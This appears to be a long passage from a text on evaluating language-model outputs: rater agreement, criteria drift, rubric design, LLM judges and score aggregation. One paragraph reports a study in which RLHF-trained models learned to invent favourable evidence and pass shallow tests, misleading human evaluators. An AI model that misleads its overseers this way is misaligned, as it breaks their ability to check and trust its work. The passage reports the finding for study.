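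Shankar and colleagues found that people often can't list all their criteria until they have seen some outputs. They asked nine practitioners who had built products on LLMs to design automatic checks for a model that read tweets. The model had to name up to three well-known people or things in each tweet, describe each in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. The participants chose criteria with the help of a tool called EvalGen, marked outputs good or bad, and thought aloud as they worked. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what those criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes *criteria drift*.

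Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they met a kind of bad output they hadn't thought of, and one who graded first found rules that weren't in the prompt. The same five also changed the meaning of criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided that only most of the items had to be proper nouns.

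The rule against hashtags caused the most trouble. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant thought the model shouldn't list Nike at all, while another accepted "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same automatic check, which looked for the hashtag character and matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. Neither had anticipated the ambiguity. A third participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

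Drift is useful when it shows what the user meant, but it can also become a way of excusing the model. The prompt in the study never mentioned proper nouns, so the two participants were free to relax a rule they had made up. If the user had written "proper nouns only", relaxing the rule from "all" to "most" would have passed outputs that broke the specification. Evaluators can guard against this by recording every change of standard and the reason for it, then rereading the earlier outputs under the final version. Shankar and colleagues compare this with teachers who change a marking scheme partway through a pile of essays and regrade the earlier ones. One of their participants instead twice failed an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

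Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would stop changing even with more time, since the criteria depend on which outputs people happen to see. Their study can't establish that, because it had only nine volunteers, who used the tool for up to 40 minutes each, and included no count of how many grades changed. Later work has mostly built on the idea without testing it. For example, *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool that derives criteria from outputs instead of asking for them at the start.

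In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) measured whether people's standards change over time. They had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven research ideas in their own fields, then another seven, typically about three weeks later. One human-written idea appeared in both sets, and the participants weren't told it would. Its average score out of 10 rose by 0.44, which could easily be chance, but individual scores moved a lot in both directions. The intraclass correlation between a person's first and second scores was 0.59, and one person's score had to change by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could confidently call it a real change of mind. Participants agreed with their own earlier ratings least on clarity (weighted kappa 0.28) and more on originality (0.60).

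The weight participants gave to each quality, such as originality or feasibility, did not change detectably, so they seem to have applied fairly stable criteria inconsistently rather than shown criteria drift. They were also rating how good an idea is, and checking whether a text fits a description, such as with a yes/no question about a villain, should give steadier results. Still, if specialists can be this inconsistent with themselves, a single reading by one person is weak evidence about any requirement that takes judgement.

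### How often readers agree

HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, shows how often qualified readers agree when using the same written criteria. Each case consists of a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion, and physicians judge whether the answer meets the criterion. In total, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, much of their agreement would be expected by chance. Agreement corrected for chance was about 0.37.

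Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out where the differences come from. They modelled each label as an overall average plus an effect for the physician, an effect for the criterion and a remainder:

$$\text{label} = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + b_{\text{criterion}} + e$$

| Source | Share of the variance in labels |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means few of them were especially strict or lenient. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so looking for bad raters wouldn't have helped much.

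Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remainder as noise in the physicians' judgement, but it must also include cases where an answer plainly met or failed its criterion and both physicians said so. The split rate allows a rough correction. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, so a split rate of 22.5% puts the variance within cases at half of 0.225, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement about the same answer therefore makes up roughly 60% of all the variance once leniency is taken out. That is still the largest part, but less than the remainder's four fifths. The other 22 points or so of the remainder are differences between answers that the physicians agreed on.

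In HealthBench, differences between criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Better wording could still matter, because HealthBench has just 34 of these criteria, which it calls consensus criteria, and presumably none of them is badly written. The figures therefore can't show how much a vague criterion would increase disagreement.

Missing information had a clearer effect. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders split on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and on 13.4% of cases where medicine itself has no firm answer. They split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously phrased, and the odds of a split were 2.55 times those for cases without uncertainty. The graders apparently found it harder to agree on how an answer should handle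 a patient who had left out something important than on how it should handle an open medical question. A similar omission in a story request would be a parent writing "make it suitable for my son" without giving his age.

This effect is also modest. The uncertainty labels account for about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is unexplained. Medical specialty, answer length and conversation topic predicted very little.

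GPT-4.1, the grader in HealthBench, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. (A split rate of 22.5% implies 77.5% agreement, so HealthBench evidently calculated those percentages another way.) GPT-4.1's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the topic. Borgohain and Mariathas add that splits between physicians limit how high any grader can score, because no single answer can match two people who disagree.

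### Two panels, one set of summaries

HealthBench's readers were all physicians, but SummEval's two panels were quite different. The judge that Narayanan used, Qwen2.5-32B, tracked only the experts, and this held for all four qualities they rated:

| Quality rated | Judge's correlation with three experts | Judge's correlation with five crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 |
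| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 |

The crowdworkers had passed a screening, spoke English as their first language and earned an average of $12 an hour. Their alpha was 0.49, higher than the experts' 0.41 in the first round, so they were evidently judging some of the same things.

Narayanan analyzed ratings of summaries from 16 systems, each of which had summarized the same 100 articles. Which system wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is what chance alone would give. The article explained 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, against about 6% by chance. The crowdworkers were probably reacting to the news story more than to the summary. Such ratings are useless for finding out which system follows instructions best, however consistent they are.

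Both panels received the same instructions, but the experts had a second round in which they could see their colleagues' scores, while the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously. The gap could come from expertise, the extra round or something else about how the work was organized, and we can't tell from the data which. The comparison also doesn't prove the experts right. Still, it gives anyone who commissions human ratings a useful check. If the ratings don't differ at all between systems that obviously differ, the readers are probably judging something else.

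Agreement also varies with the question. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), people agreed most about content (an agreement ratio of 0.779), less about style (0.641), and least about how useful a text was for copy-editing (0.400). Hosking and colleagues found good agreement on whether a model had refused to answer (0.94 on Gwet's AC1) and less on whether it had made a factual error (0.64). Refusals were rare, which pushes AC1 up, but they are also easy to see, while checking a fact means looking it up.

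### Wording that misleads readers

Readers can agree and still be wrong, because the same features of a text may fool all of them. Hosking and colleagues tested one such feature, an assertive tone. They had models write 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, with hidden instructions that changed the style. Some told the model to sound authoritative and persuasive, others to sound cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully marked a subset themselves. One type of error was inconsistency with the request, meaning that the output misstated or changed information the user had supplied. These are the shares of outputs marked as having each error, leaving out refusals:

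| Tone | Inconsistent with request: crowdworkers | Inconsistent with request: researchers | Factual error: crowdworkers | Factual error: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. Tone had no significant effect on how often crowdworkers marked irrelevant material or broken formatting, which a reader can see without looking anything up. The researchers expected this result when they made their own labels, so the exact size of the gap between their labels and the crowdworkers' is uncertain, but it is very large. The crowdworkers caught only about 13% of the inconsistencies in assertive outputs, even if every one they marked was real. If reviewers with that catch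 rate marked no failures in 300 outputs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, not 1%.

Training can make the problem worse. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people, or a program trained to imitate them, rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared small models before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators had three minutes for each item, earned twice as much for a correct verdict, and didn't know which version of the model they were reading.

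Training barely improved the answers, but evaluators approved them more often. On questions that both versions got wrong, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. On a programming task, where evaluators had ten minutes per program, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained model had learned to select or invent favourable evidence and to make its arguments consistent. Its programs passed the few simple tests that people usually try.

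These errors were wrong answers rather than failures to follow a specification. Nobody can read 5,000 tokens closely in three minutes, so the evaluators would surely have caught more with unlimited time. But people often inspect outputs at about that speed, and the models they inspect have usually had this kind of training. Someone checking that a product description mentions only features on a supplied list could make the same mistake, since an invented feature can read as smoothly as a real one.

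Length has a similar effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read a model's explanation of its answer and judged how likely the answer was to be right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers had the model sound unsure in cases where its internal probabilities were low.

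A recent study, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), suggests otherwise. It showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about health problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Accuracy had by far the largest effect on trust, which was about two points lower on a seven-point scale for inaccurate advice. Tone had little effect. But participants thought the chatbot sounded confident whether the researchers had labelled the reply confident or tentative, so the study hardly tested what happens when a reader notices the difference. Tone, accuracy and disclaimers also didn't vary independently across the 15 replies. Participants still missed some errors, with between 11% and 36% of them judging a given piece of inaccurate advice to be accurate.

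Tired or overloaded readers may be the easiest to mislead. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found that over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks, evaluators relied more on surface features and blurred criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. The scoring forms also changed between rounds, so the study can't isolate the cause. Short sessions are still a sensible precaution, as is copying out the words that meet each requirement. A reader who has to find the sentence that shows a character's loneliness will notice if there isn't one.

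### Disagreement as error and as information

When two careful readers still disagree, an evaluator can treat the difference as error. On this view, each requirement has a right answer, people miss it at random, and the cure is more people. If $R_1$ is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters is:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

For coherence in SummEval, one crowdworker's ratings had a reliability of 0.49, and the average of five crowdworkers' ratings had 0.83. Even a very clear specification would not remove all disagreement, because people also disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same borderline breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

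The other view is that disagreement is informative, often about the specification. Borgohain and Mariathas cite the researchers Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who attribute disagreement to ambiguous material, vague guidelines and real differences between people. If two readers call the gull that steals the keeper's sandwich a villain and three don't, a majority vote records "no villain" and discards the only sign that the parent's request has two meanings. The HealthBench results partly support this view, because physicians split twice as often when information was missing or ambiguous. But they still split on 13% of cases when the conversation was clear, so unclear information doesn't explain every split.

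Averaging ratings from more readers makes the result more precise, but it doesn't remove errors that the readers share. The SummEval crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable but almost uncorrelated with the experts' ratings. Similarly, five people who all trust an assertive tone will miss the same inconsistencies, and adding more readers like them won't correct the result.

The notes from the reading usually show which explanation fits. If one reader quotes "Nobody ever visits me" and the other overlooked it, the second reader made an error and can quickly correct it. If both quote the gull but disagree about what a villain is, more readers would only measure how opinion divides. The parent could settle the question in one sentence. When nobody can ask the parent, the evaluator can report the result under both readings. If ten stories in 100 have an obvious villain and another four have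 only a thieving gull, the requirement is met in 90% of stories if the gull doesn't count as a villain and in 86% if it does.

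## Turning a specification into a rubric

The argument about the gull would have been easier to settle before anyone read a story. Writing a rubric raises such questions early, because the writer has to decide what counts as meeting each requirement. Both an LLM judge and readers who have never met the parent can then apply those decisions.

### Writing the questions

The rubric writer starts by splitting the specification into single requirements. A request for something "friendly and under 100 words" becomes two, because a text can be friendly but too long. The lighthouse specification already has six parts, and only the last is difficult to turn into questions. It requires the story to show that the keeper is lonely without him ever saying so. One question that requires both halves works better than two separate questions, which would give a story about a contented keeper credit because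 he never says he is lonely.

Each requirement becomes a question that a reader can answer by pointing to something in the text. "Is it suitable for a five-year-old?" is too vague, because readers may answer it with different children in mind. "Does every word have at most two syllables?" is easy to answer but too strict, because a story would fail for using "banana", a word most five-year-olds know.

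Next come examples, which are most useful close to the line between yes and no. Here is a draft for the lighthouse story, assuming the parent has ruled that a hungry gull is not a villain:

| Question | Counts as yes | Counts as no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the story at most 150 words long? | 150 words plus a title | 151 words |
| Is the last sentence a question? | "Where do gulls sleep?" | "Where do gulls sleep? Good night." |
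| Is the lighthouse keeper telling the story? | "I lit the lamp" | "The keeper lit the lamp" |
| Is the story free of villains? | A hungry gull steals a sandwich | A gull steals the lamp oil to wreck a ship |
| Could a parent read it to a five-year-old at bedtime without changing a word? | "The foghorn mooed" | "The luminescent sea" |
| Does something show that the keeper is lonely, without the keeper saying so in any words? | A second cup, "just in case" | "Nobody ever visits me" |

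The notes from manual inspection are a good source of examples. One reader hesitated over "The sea is my only friend", and others probably will too, so the table should include the parent's ruling on that sentence.

Examples can also help an LLM judge, though not with every decision. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash mark students' chemistry answers against yes/no criteria. It agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions without examples and on 80.7% when given five marked answers. Adding the examples corrected 54 decisions but made 32 others wrong.

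The last step is to try the rubric on real outputs, including some bad ones. Two people separately score about a dozen, and any question on which they differ needs clearer wording or another example. The author should also look for a text that gets full marks but would still annoy the parent, such as the story that ends by asking for the capital of Norway. That story passes all six questions, so the author can ask whether the parent wants a seventh. Because reading outputs tends to change people's criteria, outputs scored earlier need rescoring with the final version of the rubric.

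### One overall score or several answers

Many evaluators ask for a single score from 1 to 5 instead of answers to separate yes/no questions. *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, January 2024) compared the two approaches on models from 2023. Its benchmark has 500 requests and 2,250 yes/no questions about the outputs. One expert wrote each request with its questions, and a second expert checked them. The 252 easy requests average 2.7 questions each, and the 248 hard ones average 6.3. One hard request asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. If any review runs to two sentences, the answer to "Is each of the generated hotel reviews just one sentence long?" is no.

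The benchmark's score is the *decomposed requirements following ratio* (DRFR), the number of requirements met divided by the number asked for:

$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of questions for request $i$, and $r_{i,j}$ is 1 if the output meets requirement $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Long requests therefore count for more. A model that meets both requirements of a short request and four of the eight in a long one gets 6/10, or 0.6, while averaging the two requests' ratios would give 0.75.

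Three experts rated outputs from five models for 50 of the requests, first with an overall score and then with the yes/no questions. Qin and colleagues converted both sets of ratings into verdicts on which of two outputs was better, or whether they tied. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters and corrects for chance, was 0.28 for the overall scores and 0.53 for the yes/no answers. Some of that improvement may come from the order, because the experts had already read each output before answering the questions. But the gap is large, as one would expect if people agree more easily on whether each review is one sentence long than on the difference between "good" and "excellent".

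The overall score also mixes quality with match, since its top mark was for an output that was accurate and detailed as well as faithful to the request. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used these experts' ratings to compare each output's overall score with its share of yes answers. Kendall's tau between the two was only 0.53, although the same people had given both.

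Huynh and colleagues then gave the same tasks to two LLM judges of 2024 and measured how closely each agreed with the experts:

| What the judge had to give | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Overall score, with three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Yes/no answers, all questions at once | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Yes/no answers, one question at a time | 0.464 | 0.445 |
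| Yes/no answers, one at a time, with examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |

These are again values of Kendall's tau. The results most clearly support giving a judge one question at a time. When judges saw all the questions together, they leaned heavily towards yes. The higher figures for overall scores are harder to interpret because they compare the judge's overall scores with the experts', while the other rows compare yes/no answers, and tau behaves differently when there are more ties. The higher figures therefore don't show that a judge giving an overall score would notice more violations.

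Examples made little difference to the yes/no answers, probably because they came from other requests with other questions. Huynh and colleagues also tested the judges on school essays, using examples that answered the same essay question and were scored on the same criteria. Adding these examples and background information to the rubric brought GPT-4o closer to the human raters on all 13 criteria. For word choice in one set of essays, tau rose from 0.452 to 0.554. The same change lowered Llama's tau from 0.547 to 0.507, so an edit that helps one judge needs to be retested on others.

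The essay results also suggest that splitting is worthwhile when the overall instructions are complicated. In the set where raters had to weigh many things at once to give an overall score, GPT-4o mostly agreed better with people on separate criteria than on the overall score. In two sets with simpler instructions, agreement was usually better on the overall score. Three sets of essays are too few to establish a rule, but a specification with six unrelated requirements looks more like the first set.

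The best number of levels for each criterion is less settled. Rao and Callison-Burch had a judge rate 100 invented chatbot conversations. It chose the exact label 87% of the time on a yes/no criterion and 38% to 58% of the time on four graded ones, where it was usually within one step. But the right label is easier to guess when there are only two options, and one graded criterion had a higher chance-corrected kappa than the yes/no one (0.72 against 0.64, though with partial credit for near misses). Yes/no criteria suit requirements mainly because an output either meets a requirement or doesn't.

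### Experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4

Qin and colleagues also looked for a cheaper way to answer the questions. They treated the majority answer of the three experts as correct and compared it with the majority answer of three crowdworkers and with one set of answers from GPT-4. GPT-4 answered the questions one after another in a conversation.

| | Same answer as the experts | Two models' outputs in the wrong order | Cost | Time |
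|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | (reference) | (reference) | $1,416 | 24 hours |
| Crowdworkers | 84% | 13.7% | $187.50 | 36 hours |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 3.0% | $19.40 | 1 hour |

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was better than the crowdworkers at about a tenth of the price. On the hard requests alone, its accuracy was 87%, compared with 81% for the crowdworkers.

Accuracy is a poor measure of missed violations, though, because most requirements are met. GPT-4 marked between 78% and 89% of requirements as met when it scored six newer models on the whole benchmark. On outputs like those, a rater who answered yes to everything would be right nearly as often as GPT-4 was, but balanced accuracy would have distinguished the two.

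### General criteria and criteria for one request

Each question in InFoBench applies to a single request. An evaluator could instead use a few general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, for every request. This saves a lot of writing but does little to help check whether an output matches its specification, because a reader asked "Does the output follow the instructions?" still has to work out what the instructions require and whether the output meets each requirement.

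*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested whether several Qwen models, acting as judges, preferred a physician's answer to a bad one in health conversations from HealthBench. The judges used no rubric, five general criteria, 37 criteria shared by many conversations, or criteria that physicians had written for that one conversation. The conversation-specific criteria consistently gave the highest accuracy. Broader criteria often led to ties because both answers met them.

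The test was easy for the question-specific criteria. Dhole and Agichtein produced the bad answers by telling a model to follow criteria from other, randomly chosen conversations. Such answers will tend to miss whatever is particular to the question, so they will fail criteria written for it. An on-topic answer with one dangerous mistake would have been a harder test.

General categories are still useful for reporting. Qin and colleagues labelled each specific question by type, which let them report that models did best on content and style and worst on numbers and on rules about language, such as a required dialect.

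### Checklists that a model writes

Writing 2,250 questions by hand is slow, and Qin and colleagues say it limited the size of their benchmark. TICK, a method that Cook and colleagues published in October 2024, uses a language model to write the questions instead. The model receives the request with a few sample checklists and writes two to eight yes/no questions, which a judge then answers for each output. Cook and colleagues also had models use the answers to revise their own outputs. More recent prompts are similar. One in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) has the model list the stated constraints, sketch what a strong answer needs and how an answer might fail, and only then write four to seven questions.

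Cook and colleagues found that generated checklists brought judges' scores closer to people's. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) got more mixed results. GPT-4o wrote checklists in six ways, one of them with TICK's prompt (without its samples, which Cook and colleagues had not specified). Eight judges of different sizes then used the checklists. When the task was to pick the better of two outputs, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist, and TICK's prompt was best for three. When the task was to score InFoBench outputs from 1 to 5, TICK's prompt was best for none of them and worst for one. For every judge, both the best and the worst results on this second task came from a checklist, so the choice of checklist mattered more than whether the judge had one.

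Furuhashi and colleagues also removed questions one at a time to see which ones lowered agreement with people. In the checklists that had made agreement worse, about 40% of the questions lowered it individually, mostly by a small amount. But the researchers read a sample of these questions and judged more than 85% perfectly usable, and most of those matched questions that people had written for the same requests. They suspect that the human scores are the problem. That is plausible for the InFoBench outputs, because the experts' overall scores only loosely followed their own yes/no answers.

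More than half of the InFoBench questions examined appeared in both the human-written and the generated checklists. Questions that only the model wrote often covered things the request hadn't stated, while those that only people wrote tended to concern format. Unrequested criteria are a fault in a rubric meant to judge whether an output matches the request, because the output can lose marks for omitting something the user never wanted. They can still be worth showing to the user, who may have forgotten to ask for them.

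Dhole and Agichtein found less overlap in HealthBench. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, wrote criteria for 300 conversations from the request alone. By an automatic similarity measure, it missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of its own criteria matched none of theirs. These figures depend heavily on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match. With a looser cut-off, only 9% of the model's criteria matched none of the physicians'.

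In one conversation, a woman in labour at a small rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' criteria cover arranging a transfer with the staff, what to do about a prolapsed cord, and manoeuvres that a woman in labour could not perform on herself. The model's criteria are sensible but vaguer, such as recommending transfer and listing warning signs.

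Some generated criteria also have the wrong sign. HealthBench gives positive points for good behaviour and negative points for bad, but one generated criterion takes five points off an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". Taken literally, this criterion would penalise an answer for being careful. Mistakes like this may help explain why the same answers averaged −0.04 with the generated criteria and 0.37 with the physicians'.

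Dhole and Agichtein improved the results by retrieving 20 similar conversations and showing the model the physicians' criteria for those. This retrieval step gives RubricRAG its name. The share of missed criteria fell to 41%, and the rank correlation between scores based on generated criteria and scores based on physicians' criteria rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.55. But near-duplicates also rose, from 13% to 17% of pairs of criteria.

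Stronger models have the problem too. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of outputs in which the worse one has misleading surface appeal, and had experts write criteria strictly from the instructions. Even state-of-the-art models did much worse with their own criteria than with the experts'. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports an average gain of 27% from switching to the experts' criteria, and attributes this to generated criteria favouring format and length over constraints the request only implies. The pairs were chosen to be hard, so the gain on ordinary outputs is probably smaller.

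### What goes wrong in rubrics

Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, sorted the faults into eight types. Three experts criticized 85 rubrics in four rounds, revising their list of faults after each round until they had nothing to add. The examples below apply their types to the lighthouse story, and the percentages are the shares of rubrics in which they found each fault:

| Fault | Lighthouse example | Human-written | Generated |
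|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "Is the tone right?", with no guidance | 53% | 87% |
| Non-atomic | One question covers the length, the narrator and the ending | 26% | 60% |
| Ungrounded | "Are the facts about lighthouses correct?", with nothing to check them against | 42% | 47% |
| Misaligned or rigid | "Does the keeper have a name?", which nobody asked for | 63% | 20% |
| Missing criteria | No question about villains | 47% | 37% |
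| Hackable | A point for every empty chair | 0% | 13% |
| Low signal | Only "Is it a story?" and "Is it in English?" | 21% | 40% |
| Redundant | "Is there a villain?" and "Is anyone wicked?" | 26% | 23% |

People tended to add criteria that the request didn't require, while models wrote vague questions or combined several into one. Qi and colleagues suggest having a model draft the rubric and an expert correct it, which seems sensible, although they didn't test that combination. The percentages are consistent with samples as small as 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics, so the difference in hackable rubrics could easily be due to chance. The two sets of rubrics also came from different collections with different kinds of requests, which may account for some of the other differences.

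A missing or loosely worded criterion can let a wrong answer pass, as two examples in *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrate. Across whole rubrics, the effect is weaker. Qi and colleagues counted an average of 3.7 faults in rubrics where the judge disagreed with people's preferences and 3.2 where it agreed, a correlation of 0.16 between the number of faults and disagreement.

Models are not yet good at finding faults in rubrics. GPT-5.2 identified subjective rubrics with an F1 score of 0.86, but calling every rubric subjective would score about 0.85, because about 73% of the rubrics in the table's two groups were subjective. Its F1 score for hackable rubrics was zero.

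In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a classifier that saw only the rubric text, not the output, predicted a judge's verdicts better than chance. This could mean that judges react to the wording of a criterion instead of reading the output, or just that some requirements are easier to meet than others. For example, a story is more likely to contain a lighthouse keeper than to convey unstated loneliness.

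Some evaluators remove doubtful criteria automatically. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, had several LLM judges apply each criterion to many outputs and counted how often all of them agreed. If they agreed on $a$ of $n$ outputs, the criterion's score is:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{a + 1}{n + 2}$$

Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator keeps a criterion from getting a perfect score on very little evidence. With a cut-off of 0.80, a criterion stays if the judges agreed on nine of ten outputs (10/12, or 0.83), but not if they agreed on only eight (9/12, or 0.75). The method needs at least three judges, because with two it only repeats their ordinary pairwise agreement.

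On a set of legal tasks, the filter raised kappa between the judges' majority and human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. Part of the rise may come from leaving out the hard questions. A criterion's score was a weak predictor of whether the judges were right on it (the correlation with human agreement was 0.13). The judges still marked criteria as met more often than people did. On one set of financial tasks, the filter discarded 338 of 624 criteria.

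Discarding criteria is risky when checking a specification. Three judges will nearly always agree on who tells the lighthouse story but often disagree about the loneliness, so the filter could remove the requirement that the parent cares about most, even though it is still in the request. The filter also can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It is better to reword a low-scoring question or give it to a person than to discard it. People should check the new wording too, since in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clearer criteria raised agreement among judges but not between judges and people.

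### Combining the answers into a verdict

Suppose two lighthouse stories are ready. In story A the keeper says that nobody ever visits, and everything else is fine. Story B handles the loneliness beautifully but runs to 170 words and doesn't end with a question. If a requirement counts as 1 when met and 0 when not, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, the weighted score is:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

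| Requirement | Story A | Story B | Equal weights | Loneliness counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 150 words | Met | Not met | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| Ends with a question | Met | Not met | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| Keeper tells it | Met | Met | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| No villain | Met | Met | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| Suits a five-year-old at bedtime | Met | Met | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| Unstated loneliness | Not met | Met | 1/6 | 0.5 |
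| **Score of A** | | | 5/6 | 0.5 |
| **Score of B** | | | 4/6 | 0.8 |

A wins with equal weights and B wins easily with the other weights, even though the judgments of both stories are the same. If loneliness has weight $w$ and the other five requirements share the rest equally, A scores $1 - w$ and B scores $1 - \tfrac{2}{5}(1 - w)$, so B wins when $w$ exceeds 2/7 (about 0.29).

Weighting questions equally is also a choice, though often an unintended one. If two questions test the same requirement about villains, that requirement counts twice. Skipped questions also affect the score. Rao and Callison-Burch let a judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and the evaluator decides how to score that answer. If a story passes four questions, fails one, and has a sixth that the judge can't assess, it scores 4/5 if the evaluator drops the sixth question and 4/6 if the evaluator counts it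 as a failure.

An evaluator doesn't need weights to check whether a story matches the whole specification, and both A and B fail that check. Weights can affect the choice between imperfect outputs, but not when one output *Pareto-dominates* the other, meaning it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. For example, a story C that was too long but otherwise fine would dominate B and score higher with any positive weights. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so a rubric without weights doesn't determine which is better.

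LLM judges may name a winner even when neither answer dominates. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using a benchmark called TradeoffBench. It consists of pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as sums and unit conversions, with five yes/no criteria, including correctness, conciseness and the use of a required word. In the first test, the judges received only a list of which answer had won each criterion, or whether the two had tied. Their instructions were to choose a winner only if one answer dominated, and not to weight the criteria or take a majority vote.

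Without step-by-step reasoning, six open-weight models handled every dominant pair and every equal pair correctly. But on the 1,345 pairs where each answer won at least one criterion, they picked a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the two answers. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer both times, that answer had won more criteria, so the choice matched the majority vote that the prompt had forbidden.

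Reasoning almost eliminated this error. In a separate test on similar lists, three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements. GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger judge, then read the actual answers. When it had the rule, it named no winner in any of 400 presentations of conflicting pairs. Without any instruction about trade-offs, it named a winner in 176 of them, and in 119 of those it didn't mention the assumption behind its choice. Choosing a winner is a reasonable response to a request for one, but anyone reading such a verdict would think the rubric had settled it.

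A judge can also follow the rule and still wrongly name a winner, because it scores the criteria differently from people. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers where four human raters agreed that each answer was better in some respect. Even with the rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 usable presentations. In all 16, its own scores had one answer dominating the other.

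The same thing happens between people. Pan and colleagues used the dominance rule to predict which of two answers a person would prefer overall. The prediction was wrong in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when they used that person's own scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and in 28.8% when they used the average scores of three other raters. If the aim is to find the story this parent would choose, it matters a great deal whose answers go into the rubric.

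A user can settle a conflict without supplying exact weights. In another set of human ratings, Pan and colleagues allowed the weight of each of four criteria to be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, and named a winner only if it won under every permitted combination. This decided 80.5% of comparisons, up from 78.0% with dominance alone. The extra decisions contradicted the rater's overall choice more often, 3.9% of the time compared with 0.9% for the others. For the two lighthouse stories, if the parent says that unstated loneliness matters more than the length and the ending put together, B wins whatever the exact weights are.

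## How an LLM judge produces a score

To get each verdict in a rubric's total, a program sends a prompt to a language model and converts the reply into a number. The prompt's contents and the conversion method can matter more than the choice of model.

### One judgement from start to finish

An evaluator who wants to know whether the lighthouse keeper's loneliness shows might send this:

> Check whether the story below meets one requirement. Ignore how good the story is.
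>
> Request: Write a bedtime story of at most 150 words for a five-year-old, told by a lighthouse keeper who is lonely but never says so. No villain. End with a question.
>
> Question: Does something in the story show that the keeper is lonely, without the keeper saying so in any words?
>
> Counts as yes: the keeper puts out a second cup, "just in case".
>
> Counts as no: the keeper says "Nobody ever visits me", or nothing in the story suggests loneliness.
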